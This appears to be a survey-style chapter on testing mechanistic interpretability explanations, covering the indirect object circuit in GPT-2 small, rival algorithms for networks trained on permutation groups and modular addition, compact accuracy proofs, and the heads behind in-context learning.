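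Hadad and colleagues certify faithfulness instead of stability. They use software that proves bounds on a network's outputs to show that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance of the full network's for every input in a continuous region around the given examples. A related proof covers every ablation value that such a region can produce. On a network that recognises handwritten digits, an ordinary search that checked only sampled inputs found circuits that met this standard 19% of the time. The certified circuits met it every time by construction. They had about 16 neurons instead of 13, and each search took ten minutes instead of a third of a second. So far the method works only on small image networks, because the proofs require too much computation for larger ones.

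Neither certificate shows what the components compute. A stability certificate doesn't even rule out chance, since a search that returned the same arbitrary edges for every prompt would have every edge certified. Anani and colleagues warn against treating certified circuits as complete accounts of a model's behaviour.

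## Testing on inputs where the explanations disagree

A circuit can perform better than chance even if its description is wrong. To distinguish between two algorithms that the same heads might run, a researcher needs inputs on which the algorithms give different answers. All the plausible algorithms output "Mary" on the 15 templates of the indirect object task, so testing more prompts of that kind wouldn't help.

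Wang and colleagues introduce the solution to the task as predicting the name that isn't the subject of the last clause, but they describe the circuit as dropping every repeated name. A researcher can find inputs that separate these rules by checking what each step of one algorithm requires. Dropping repeated names works only if one name is left, and none is left if both names occur twice.

The table applies both rules, and a variant that drops only the most frequent name, to four prompts.

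| Prompt | Drop every repeated name | Avoid the subject of the last clause | Drop the most frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| One more sentence about John | Mary | Mary | Mary |
| One more sentence about Mary | Nobody left | Mary | Tie |
| Two more sentences about Mary | Nobody left | Mary | John |

Some algorithms give the same answer on every possible prompt, so only experiments on the network's internals can distinguish them. Copying the name that occurs only once and dropping repeated names are two such algorithms.

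### Repeating the right name

Wang and colleagues tried the third kind of prompt on GPT-2 small. They inserted a sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before the last clause. As a control, they inserted the same sentences about John instead.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
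| Extra sentence about John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence does not hurt performance by itself. A network that only avoided the subject of the last clause should have done equally well with both kinds of sentence, so the jump from 0.4% to 23.4% is strong evidence that this rule is not the full explanation.

The result doesn't fit the three-step algorithm either. Because both names are repeated, a network that ran only those steps would have no name left to output. It would presumably output "John" about half the time, with a mean logit difference near 0, but GPT-2 small still favoured "Mary" on more than three quarters of the prompts. Repetition clearly matters, but something else also favours "Mary" when both names are repeated.

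Wang and colleagues caution that the prompts are simple enough that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit. They also say they don't fully understand what happens inside the network on these prompts. The S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", and their analysis doesn't cover that pattern because it never occurs in the original task.

The control doesn't address another rival hypothesis, that the network avoids names it has recently seen as the subject of a sentence. "Mary" is the subject of all five sentences that Wang and colleagues inserted, so they would also cause errors in such a network. Inserting "The clerk greeted Mary" would repeat the name without making it a subject. If the network detects repetition, this sentence should cause about as many errors as the others.

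### A circuit that beats the network

Wang and colleagues scored only the full network on these prompts. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (*Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2024) also scored the published circuit, on 200 prompts with one added sentence about Mary ("Mary was happy") and 200 with two. They expected the circuit to fail on both kinds. They read its algorithm as dropping the most frequent name, so they expected it even to switch to "John" when "Mary" occurred three times.

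| Prompts | Network's logit difference | Published circuit | Circuit with added connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 | |
| One extra sentence about Mary | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Two extra sentences about Mary | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The network performed worse, as it had for Wang and colleagues, though the drop was smaller with one extra sentence. The circuit's performance hardly dropped. With two extra sentences, its logit difference was 2.6 times the network's, so the circuit isn't a faithful account of what the network does on these prompts.

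Nainani and colleagues attribute the circuit's success to how researchers score it. The circuit includes the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John". When researchers run the circuit alone, they replace those heads' outputs everywhere else, including at the second "Mary", with averages over sentences without a repeated name. The S-inhibition heads therefore receive the signal that "John" is repeated but not that "Mary" is. In effect, the researchers' choice of which positions to keep determines which name the circuit avoids. This makes no difference on ordinary prompts, because only one name is repeated.

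The attention patterns support this explanation. In the full network, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "Mary" and the second "John", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to the second "John" as to the second "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend more to the second "John" even in the full network, which may be part of why the network still does fairly well.

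Nainani and colleagues ran a better test by restoring the missing information. When they restored the connections from the second "Mary" to the duplicate token and previous token heads, the circuit's logit difference fell from 2.72 to 1.62. Restoring the connections from the first "Mary" had little effect. For the prompts with two extra sentences, they restored the connections from both later mentions.

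They also repeated the path patching from the original study on the new prompts. It picked out the same name movers and S-inhibition heads, and no new head had a comparable effect. They conclude that the network reuses all 26 heads and needs only 10 or 20 connections beyond the original 110.

The scores support reuse of these heads more clearly for two extra sentences than for one. With two, the added connections shrink the gap between circuit and network from 1.95 to 0.25. With one, the circuit's score goes from 0.60 too high to 0.50 too low, which is barely an improvement. The path-patching results are better evidence for reuse. Even if the network does reuse these heads, the published algorithm is wrong as stated, because the network doesn't simply drop every repeated name.

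It is unclear how the network chooses when both names are repeated. It does better when "Mary" is the first name in the prompt, and Nainani and colleagues suggest that previous token head 2.2 is the reason, since it attends mostly to whichever name comes first. But more attention to "Mary" would seem to make the network less likely to choose that name, because previous token heads help the induction heads detect repetition. The evidence for head 2.2's role comes mainly from its attention patterns, and Nainani and colleagues leave a closer study to later work.

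### The network's own mistakes

Researchers can sometimes find inputs where the algorithm and the network disagree without constructing special prompts. The published algorithm gives the right name on every ordinary prompt, but GPT-2 small sometimes gives the wrong one, so the two disagree wherever the network makes an error.

*Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* uses these errors to test circuits. GPT-2 small made 884 errors on 100,000 indirect object prompts. For each circuit, the paper calculates how often it chose the same name as the network, separately for prompts the network got right and prompts it got wrong. A program that always chose the correct name would score 100% on the first group and 0% on the second.

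Under mean ablation, the four tested circuits matched 97.3% to 99.5% of the network's correct answers but only 11.4% to 41.7% of its errors. The circuits were the 26 heads and three found by the automated methods ACDC, EAP-IG (which estimates each edge's importance from gradients) and Edge Pruning (which learns which edges to switch off). EAP-IG's circuit matched the most errors, but it contains 6,498 edges, about a fifth of the network. All three automated methods were designed to match the network's full output, including its mistakes, so a preference for right answers can't explain their circuits' low scores on errors.

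A less interesting explanation is that the errors are close calls. If the network scores "John" only slightly above "Mary", almost any disturbance will change the answer back to "Mary". To check this, the researchers paired errors with correct answers whose margins were within 0.1 logits of theirs, and compared only those pairs. They found matches for 805 of the 884 errors.

| Circuit | Errors matched | Gap between correct answers and errors (percentage points) | Gap for answers with equal margins |
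|---|---|---|---|
| 26 heads | 15.2% | 84.3 | 80.1 |
| ACDC | 11.8% | 85.5 | 79.8 |
| EAP-IG | 41.7% | 57.4 | 39.5 |
| Edge Pruning | 11.4% | 86.9 | 81.9 |

Small margins account for almost a third of the gap for EAP-IG and very little of it for the others. They matter much more in some other tasks. On a set of difficult science questions, one circuit in Llama-3.1 8B matched 80.0% of the model's correct answers and 54.9% of its errors. When only correct answers with margins like the errors' were counted, the circuit matched 46.7% of them, so the gap disappeared. This comparison is therefore needed before concluding from a low score on errors that a circuit lacks something specific to errors.

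The researchers then searched 3,574 combinations of a head and a kind of position for additions to the 26 heads that would reproduce more errors without losing many correct answers, and chose 63. On 26,000 held-out prompts, which included 225 errors, the share of errors that the circuit matched rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. Its agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 points on those prompts, but by 0.85 points on a fresh set of 5,200, more than the 0.5 they had meant to allow.

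The additions more than triple the number of nodes, so some improvement might come from size alone. Random additions with the same structure matched between 17% and 41% of the errors, with a median of 29%. The selected additions might also have only made the circuit more likely to answer "John". The researchers tested this by adding a constant to the repeated name's score, adjusted to give the same agreement on correct answers, and this matched only 20% of the errors. Since the selected additions did far better than both controls, they must carry information about which prompts the network gets wrong.

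Part of that information comes from the object. Given "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to", for example, the network wrongly answers "Courtney". The researchers studied the 137 errors that the larger circuit reproduced and the original did not. When they replaced what the added heads read at the object's position with what those heads would have read for "snack", the circuit switched to the right name on 107 of them. When they also held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. So the object affects the answer largely by changing the signal about which name to avoid. The researchers don't know which property of the object matters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi's finding about "the keys" also suggests that the object affects the answer.

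The published algorithm gives the object no role, so it is incomplete on these prompts. That omission is acceptable in an explanation of how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, because the object's influence changes fewer than 1% of answers, but not in an explanation of how the model chooses between the names. The researchers call matching the network's errors a necessary test but not a sufficient one. They recommend fixing the two groups of prompts before scoring any circuit and reporting the size of each group. In tasks with more than two possible answers, the circuit has to give the same wrong answer as the network.

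### One circuit for two mechanisms

A circuit can also hide differences in how the network handles prompts that it gets right. Researchers usually average each component's importance over a whole dataset, which assumes that the network handles every prompt in the same way. If it uses one mechanism for half of the prompts and another for the rest, the circuit search may return a circuit that contains both.

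In one experiment in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) gave Llama-3.1 8B addition problems such as "10 + 50 =" and questions about which object was in which box. They found a circuit for each task and a third for an equal mixture of the two, keeping the most important 5% of edges each time. In their scoring, 1 means the circuit matches the full network.

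| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit scores at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Someone who saw only the mixed dataset would have no reason to suspect two mechanisms. But the mixed circuit mostly combines the two single-task circuits. Of its edges, 15% appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither.

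The one-mechanism and two-mechanism explanations predict the same score on the mixture, but they differ on whether a circuit found on one group of prompts transfers to the other. Rai and colleagues therefore wrote several versions of each task, for example with two or three people, or with single letters instead of names, and tested 136 pairs of versions across three models. Both circuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. For the indirect object task, the counts were 3, 14 and 4.

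The pairs in which neither circuit transfers are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. One-way transfer is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other. Rai and colleagues counted any loss larger than the sampling noise as a failure to transfer, so some failures may be small.

Transfer is a better test than comparing edges, since *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different edges can carry out the same computation. A lack of overlap alone therefore doesn't show that the network is doing something different. This weakens a result from Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), who found in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that different templates activate different edges in GPT-2 small, including on the indirect object task. In a task about singular and plural verbs, the templates formed two groups whose circuits had almost no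 edges in common. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every way of phrasing it.

In practice researchers rarely know in advance which prompts belong together. Rai and colleagues suggest an extra step before the search:

1. Estimate how important every edge is for each prompt separately.
2. Group prompts with similar patterns of important edges, using a standard clustering method.
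3. Find a circuit for each group.
4. Score every circuit on held-out prompts of every kind.

When Rai and colleagues grouped a mixture of indirect object prompts and repeated sequences for GPT-2 small, they got seven groups, each containing prompts from only one task. The circuits for the sequence groups scored well on sequences and near zero on almost all the indirect object prompts, and the indirect object circuits did the reverse. As a control, they also divided the prompts into groups at random. The circuits for the random groups worked on both tasks, so they revealed no boundary between the tasks.

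Researchers can't infer the number of mechanisms from the number of groups. The method divided two tasks into seven groups, some of which mixed versions of a task. Within single tasks, Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of versions they had written, which researchers with an unlabelled dataset couldn't do. The method separated the prompts in all seven pairs where neither circuit had transferred, but the circuits' scores showed a clear boundary in only four of those pairs, compared with two pairs for random groups. For the other pairs, the method wasn't consistently better than random grouping. Researchers can use it to find candidate groups, which they still need to test.

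### Choosing inputs without a fully specified rival

If no rival explanation is detailed enough to give predictions, a researcher can rank inputs by how badly the circuit matches the network. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) did this in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They paired 1,000 indirect object prompts with 1,000 donors, ran the circuit on all one million pairs, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the network's. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. The mean divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64.

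The donor could mention a different place and object, because the published algorithm doesn't use either. With the same place and object in both sentences, the mean divergence fell to 0.59. The divergence doesn't directly refute an account of how the network chooses between two names, because it covers the whole vocabulary, and in many of the worst cases the circuit's top prediction was "them". But even with matched donors, the circuit sometimes confidently gave the repeated name or one from the donor when the network was right.

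The worst cases can suggest a rival explanation. Given the prompt "Then, Erica and Justin went to the house. Justin gave a kiss to", the network predicts "Erica", while the circuit, with several donors, predicts "them". Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that many of the worst cases involved romantic objects, and suggested that parts of the network outside the circuit become active only in such contexts. Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace, and the other four involve a basketball. But in all ten, going by the usual gender of the names, a man gives something to a woman and the donor sentence names only men. A mechanism that tracks gender would fit these ten cases at least as well. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso report further evidence for the romantic explanation, but a direct test would vary the object and the genders independently.

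Ranking can also miss rare failures. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate how many samples it takes to bound a high percentile of the divergence. With 1,049 independent pairs, for example, there is a 95% probability that the sample's 99.5th percentile is at least as high as the true 99th percentile. This doesn't bound the divergence on the worst 1% of pairs, and GPT-2 small makes mistakes on fewer than 1% of its prompts.

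Ranking inputs by the raw difference between circuit and network is safer than ranking them by the percentage difference, which can become very large when the network's preference is close to zero. Wu and colleagues found that the raw difference tended to be smaller on those prompts, so a researcher ranking by percentage would have picked the wrong inputs.

The stated algorithm uses only the names and how often they occur, so the object, the place, the verb and the order of the names should not matter. A researcher can test this by changing one of these at a time and checking whether the network's preference changes. Both the object and the order of the names have turned out to matter, at least on some prompts.

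Once a pattern appears, the researcher should run both the network and the circuit on new prompts, half with the suspected feature and half without, using names and templates that weren't in the search. If the network and circuit agree with each other but not with the algorithm, the researcher may have found the right heads but described them wrongly. If the circuit follows the algorithm and the network doesn't, then probably either the circuit is missing something or the ablation is supplying the answer, as it did when "Mary" was repeated.

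## Cases where researchers tested rival explanations

Small networks trained on mathematical tasks are easier to study than GPT-2 small because a researcher can run them on every possible input and work out exactly what a proposed algorithm would do. Even so, researchers have published conflicting explanations of the same networks.

### Combining permutations

A permutation is a way of rearranging items. Five cards in a row have 120 permutations, and performing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a collection with this kind of operation a group, and this one is named S₅. The network's task is to take two permutations, a and b, and output the combined permutation ab.

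The network has one hidden layer. Each neuron adds a number that depends only on a to a number that depends only on b, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise (ReLU). That output raises or lowers the scores of the 120 possible answers. The dispute is about how the neurons combine to produce the right answer.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices. Their explanation uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each permutation so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The simplest useful one is the sign, a 1 × 1 matrix that is 1 if the permutation consists of an even number of swaps and −1 if the number is odd. The sign can't identify a permutation, because 60 of them share each value. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and gives each of the 120 permutations a different one. According to Chughtai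 and colleagues, the network works in three steps:

1. The input weights look up ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. The hidden layer multiplies them to get ρ(ab).
3. The output weights score each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab) times the inverse of ρ(c). The trace is largest when c = ab.

Several kinds of evidence supported the explanation. Two patterns of scores, one predicted from the sign representation and one from the standard representation, explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's logits. The input weights lay almost entirely in the directions for these two representations. Removing the part of the hidden layer's activations corresponding to the standard ρ(ab) raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than random guessing (4.8). Removing the parts that are noise according to the explanation did not raise the loss and often lowered it.

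### Cosets

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), Stander, Yu and colleagues trained the same kind of network on the same task and reached a different conclusion. Their explanation relies on cosets, which are easiest to understand through an example with three cards.

Three cards have six permutations. Two of these, doing nothing and swapping the other two cards, leave the first card in place. Combining these two in any order never moves the first card, so they form a smaller group inside the larger one, called a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of the first and third places gives the two permutations that move the first card to third place. This pair is a coset of the subgroup. Another coset contains the two permutations that move the first card to second place. The three pairs together contain all six permutations, and both permutations in a pair send the first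 card to the same place.

With five cards, a neuron can use cosets to test whether ab moves the card in place 1 to place 5. This happens if permutation a moves that card to the place from which permutation b moves a card to place 5. Stander and colleagues give an example of the numbers such a neuron could use.

| Place | Number if a moves the first card here | Number if b moves the card here to place 5 |
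|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 | 2 | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −2 | 2 |
| 5 | −4 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel only if the places match. If a moves the first card to place 2 and b takes a card from place 2 to place 5, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the neuron outputs zero. If b instead takes a card from place 4 to place 5, the sum is 4, and the neuron lowers the scores of all the permutations that move the first card to place 5. ReLU turns negative sums into zero, so the network needs a second neuron with the signs reversed to detect those cases. Together, the 25 combinations of a starting place and a final place identify every permutation.

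### What the two explanations predict

Much of the evidence for matrix multiplication can't distinguish the two explanations. For the standard representation, the trace in step 3 equals the number of cards that ab and c put in the same place, minus one. Neurons that penalise c for each card it misplaces produce a score that rises with the same count. Both explanations predict the same pattern of logits, so the 84.8% doesn't favour either.

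The neurons' inputs provide a better test. If a neuron only needs some combination of entries from a 4 × 4 matrix, the number it gets from the permutation *a* could take many different values. Under the coset explanation, it should take only a few, one for each coset. Stander and colleagues searched all 156 subgroups of S₅ for the one that best fitted each neuron. In 128 networks trained on S₅ and 100 trained on S₆, more than 99.2% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than they did overall. For the vast majority, the variation within cosets was less than a millionth of the overall variation. There would be no reason to expect this if the networks were multiplying matrices.

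Stander and colleagues also compared the neurons' output weights. The average correlation was 81.4% between neurons that use the same coset, and −0.2% between neurons that use different but related subgroups, such as the one that fixes card 1 and the one that fixes card 2. Neurons of the second kind often belong to the same representation, so under the matrix explanation they would be parts of one circuit. Apart from the sign of the permutation, the researchers found no evidence of a look-up table of matrices or of matrix multiplication in the hidden layer.

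But the coset explanation also allows neurons that the networks don't learn. Suppose we add 1 to every number in the middle column of the table and subtract 1 from every number in the last column. The sums stay the same, so the neuron works exactly as before. Adding a constant mixes in another representation, the trivial one, which assigns 1 to every permutation, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that each neuron uses only one representation.

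*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proposed an explanation that accounts for both observations. For three cards, the standard representation turns each permutation into a rotation or reflection of an equilateral triangle, which moves corners onto corners. For five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set.

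Each neuron uses a pair of corners and a fixed direction. Permutation a moves one corner, b moves the other, and the neuron compares how far along the direction the two corners end up. Each of these two numbers can take only five values because there are only five corners, which explains the cosets. The numbers also come from the matrices of a single representation, which explains the other observation. The corners are centred on zero, so the five values must average zero, which rules out the shifted numbers. A full circuit has at least one neuron for each of the 25 pairs of corners, all using the same direction.

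This explanation also accounts for a result that the matrix explanation doesn't predict. S₅ has two representations with 4 × 4 matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn the standard one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a full circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard one and 100 for the other. Across all the representations of S₅, the smaller the minimum circuit, the more often networks learn the representation. Wu and colleagues already knew the frequencies, but they couldn't have adjusted the sizes to fit them, because the sizes follow from the mathematics.

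### Interventions that any explanation would pass

Stander and colleagues had also tested their explanation with interventions. For instance, the coset explanation predicts that reversing the sign of both inputs to every neuron should not reduce performance, because numbers that cancelled before still cancel, but that reversing only one should severely reduce it. The results matched these predictions.

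Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on networks that add numbers modulo 53, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, the only subgroups are the whole group and the one that contains only zero. These networks can't use cosets, so the coset explanation must be false for them.

| Intervention | Accuracy on S₅, Stander and colleagues | Accuracy modulo 53, Wu and colleagues |
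|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Exchange the weights for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the sign of both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Reverse the sign of one input | 0% | 0% |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise with an average of 1 | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise with an average of −1 | 98% | 83.17% |

Every intervention has an effect in the same direction in both columns, so the results provide almost no evidence for cosets in particular. Stander and colleagues had singled out one effect as strange because matrix multiplication doesn't predict it. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to less than 10⁻¹². It also lowered the loss modulo 53, from 0.071 to 0.0045. ReLU(u) equals u/2 + |u|/2, and in a ρ-set circuit the u/2 terms cancel out across the neurons. Replacing ReLU with |u| therefore roughly doubles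 the scores, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

### A guaranteed bound on accuracy

An explanation that captures how a network works should help someone prove that the network gives the right answers without running it on every input. Gross and colleagues developed this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small one-layer transformers that output the largest of several numbers. Their program, called a verifier, takes the network's weights and the explanation and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach.

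The verifier that Wu and colleagues wrote for S₅ works like this:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows the ρ-set algorithm exactly.
2. It calculates the idealised network's margin, the gap between its score for the right answer and its highest score for a wrong one.
3. From the weights, it calculates an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
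4. It counts an input as guaranteed if the margin is larger than this limit.

Suppose the idealised network scores the right answer 6 points above every other answer. If the errors in the real network can shrink this gap by at most 4 points, the real network must also be right. If they could shrink it by 7 points, the real network may be right or wrong.

The verifier doesn't assume that the explanation is correct. A false explanation produces an idealised network that is far from the real one, which weakens the guarantee but can't make it overstate the real network's accuracy. This test is stricter than most ablation tests because the proof has to account for everything in the weights, including the parts that the explanation ignores.

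Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations would also prove its accuracy and give the exact figure. But that requires no understanding of the network, so an explanation gets credit only if it shortens the proof. The ρ-set explanation shortens it because all the neurons in a circuit share one direction. The idealised network's score for a candidate answer therefore depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer, so the margin is the same for every input and the verifier needs to calculate it only once. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that this method rewards both accuracy and simplicity.

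Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and compared the verifiers.

| Verifier | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Coset explanation | 0% | not reported here |
| ρ-set explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The ρ-set explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Wu and colleagues inspected the failures and found another 45 networks that visibly depart from the explanation. In some, the neurons don't share a single direction, and in others, some pairs of corners are missing. Without those 45, the average guarantee rises to 91.7%. They therefore claim to understand only about half of the networks, and they noticed the problem with the rest because the proofs failed.

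The 0% bound for cosets is only weak evidence against the coset explanation. Someone has to translate an explanation into a verifier by hand, and a clumsy translation can give a poor bound even when the explanation is good. Wu and colleagues say that their coset verifier may have been more pessimistic than necessary, and that a poor bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation. They also couldn't get a useful bound from the matrix explanation, which doesn't specify how the ReLU neurons carry out the multiplication. A tight bound is stronger evidence for an explanation because it is hard to get by luck.

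Gross and colleagues identify errors without structure as the main obstacle to extending their proofs to larger networks. A proof has to assume that all the small deviations from the explanation push towards the wrong answer at once, and these worst-case errors accumulate from one step to the next. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of typical behaviour instead of guarantees.

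### Two ways to add on a clock

Adding modulo a number is like adding hours on a clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They found that it places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa, where w is a multiple of 2π/113. It then adds the two angles with the identities

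cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

The network's score for each candidate c is cos(w(a + b − c)), which is largest when c is the right answer. The network computes this score on five circles, each with a different frequency w, and adds the results. A weighted sum of these five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the logits. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, and removing all the others slightly improved it.

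Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, call this the Clock algorithm and describe a rival, the Pizza algorithm. It also places the numbers on a circle, but takes the midpoint between the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. The coordinates of the midpoint are

(cos(wa) + cos(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × cos(w(a + b)/2),

(sin(wa) + sin(wb)) / 2 = cos(w(a − b)/2) × sin(w(a + b)/2).

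The midpoint therefore lies on a line through the centre at half the total angle, w(a + b)/2. Its distance from the centre is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which depends on the difference between the two numbers. Each answer has its own line, like a cut across a pizza. The network then doubles the angle, which turns each line into a single direction, and scores c by

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

This is the Clock score multiplied by the distance from the centre. On a 12-hour clock, the two algorithms give the right answer these scores for four sums that all equal 8:

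| Sum | Difference | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 + 5 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 2 + 6 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 + 7 | 6 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The points for 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle, and the Pizza algorithm can't compute the answer from it. A network that uses this algorithm needs several circles, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another.

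Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. One has ordinary attention and the other has constant attention weights. To distinguish between the algorithms the models might use, they tested whether the right answer's logit depends on a − b. They divided the logit's variation among pairs with the same difference by its variation across all pairs. The ratio was 0.17 for constant attention, so the difference largely determines the logit in that model, and 0.85 for ordinary attention.

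They also checked how the logits respond to small changes in the two inputs. The Pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the same small change to either input should have the same effect. In the Clock algorithm, the effect of changing one input depends on the value of the other. The similarity between the responses to changes in each input was 99.37% for the model with constant attention and 33.36% for the model with ordinary attention.

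These results fit what each network can compute. The Clock algorithm has to multiply information from one input by information from the other, which attention can do. The Pizza algorithm needs only something like an absolute value, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

Both the Clock and Pizza algorithms use circles and a handful of frequencies, so finding these in the weights doesn't help to choose between them. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the network with constant attention, the Clock formula explained about 75% of the variance in its logits, while the Pizza formula explained 99%. A researcher who tested only the Clock formula might have accepted it and attributed the remaining variance to noise.

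### Later work on modular addition

Zhong and colleagues found the Clock algorithm in a transformer of the same kind that Nanda and colleagues studied, which supports the earlier explanation of that network. But not every network that learns modular addition uses the Clock algorithm. As Zhong and colleagues varied the width of the network and the strength of attention, the networks switched sharply between the Clock and Pizza algorithms. Some ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza algorithm in parallel, and others used more complex procedures that don't involve circles.

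Wu and colleagues connect this to the dispute about permutations by describing how ReLU neurons can compute the Pizza score. In work they cite by Yip and colleagues, each neuron has its own phase φ and computes ReLU(cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ)). For each candidate c, it multiplies the result by cos(wc + 2φ) and adds the product to c's score. Averaged over many evenly spread phases, these contributions are proportional to |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the Pizza formula. Chughtai and colleagues had presented the Clock algorithm as a special case of matrix multiplication, in which the matrices are rotations. The Pizza algorithm produces the same rotation, but scaled by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, a factor that an exact matrix product wouldn't contain.

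The survey by Barez and colleagues still presents modular addition as the most complete demonstration of another use for explanations, tracking a circuit as it forms. These networks memorise their training examples early on, and much later they suddenly start to get new examples right, which researchers call grokking. Measures based on the trigonometric explanation show the general solution growing gradually before the sudden improvement. This is a success for the explanation, since the growth wasn't visible from accuracy alone. But these measures probably wouldn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, because both depend on the same few frequencies.

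Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to compare networks without first identifying their algorithms. They make variants of each network by altering components that don't affect its behaviour. If two networks share an algorithm, the internal activations of a variant of one should be about as similar to the other network's as to those of the network it was made from.

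Researchers tested a method for scoring how similar two models' algorithms are, using transformers they had built by hand to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. On a scale from 0 to 1, pairs of sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On the indirect object task, comparisons between GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13, while comparisons within the two families scored 0.73 and 0.92. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. However, the method relies on knowing which components don't matter, so a mistake in the circuit could carry over into the comparison.

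### Learning from examples in the prompt

The third dispute is about which heads are responsible for in-context learning, such as translating a word into French after seeing a few translated words in the prompt. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) argued that induction heads play a major part in it, in large models as well as small ones.

The weights of a large model are hard to analyse directly, so "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" defined induction heads only by their copying of repeated sequences. The paper then tried to show that the same heads contribute to learning from the prompt more broadly. Repeating a sequence is a simple form of such learning, and a head that matches similar items as well as identical ones might be able to follow a pattern of examples. Redwood Research later used causal scrubbing to show that even the copying is more complicated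 than the standard description, but this doesn't settle how much the heads contribute to learning from examples.

The rival explanation of in-context learning gives the main role to function vector heads. These heads encode the task itself, such as "translate into French", and later parts of the model apply that encoding to a new word. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Yin and Steinhardt compared function vector heads with induction heads in a range of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They found that the two kinds of head are distinct but correlated.

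That correlation makes a simple ablation hard to interpret. Suppose a model has ten induction heads and ten function vector heads, with four heads in both groups. If ablating all the induction heads lowers accuracy from 80% to 50%, the drop may come from losing the induction heads in general or just the four shared heads. To distinguish these explanations, the researcher has to leave the shared heads intact and ablate the other six of each kind separately, with six random heads as a control. Yin and Steinhardt concluded from their ablations that learning from a few examples depends mainly on function vector heads, especially in larger models.

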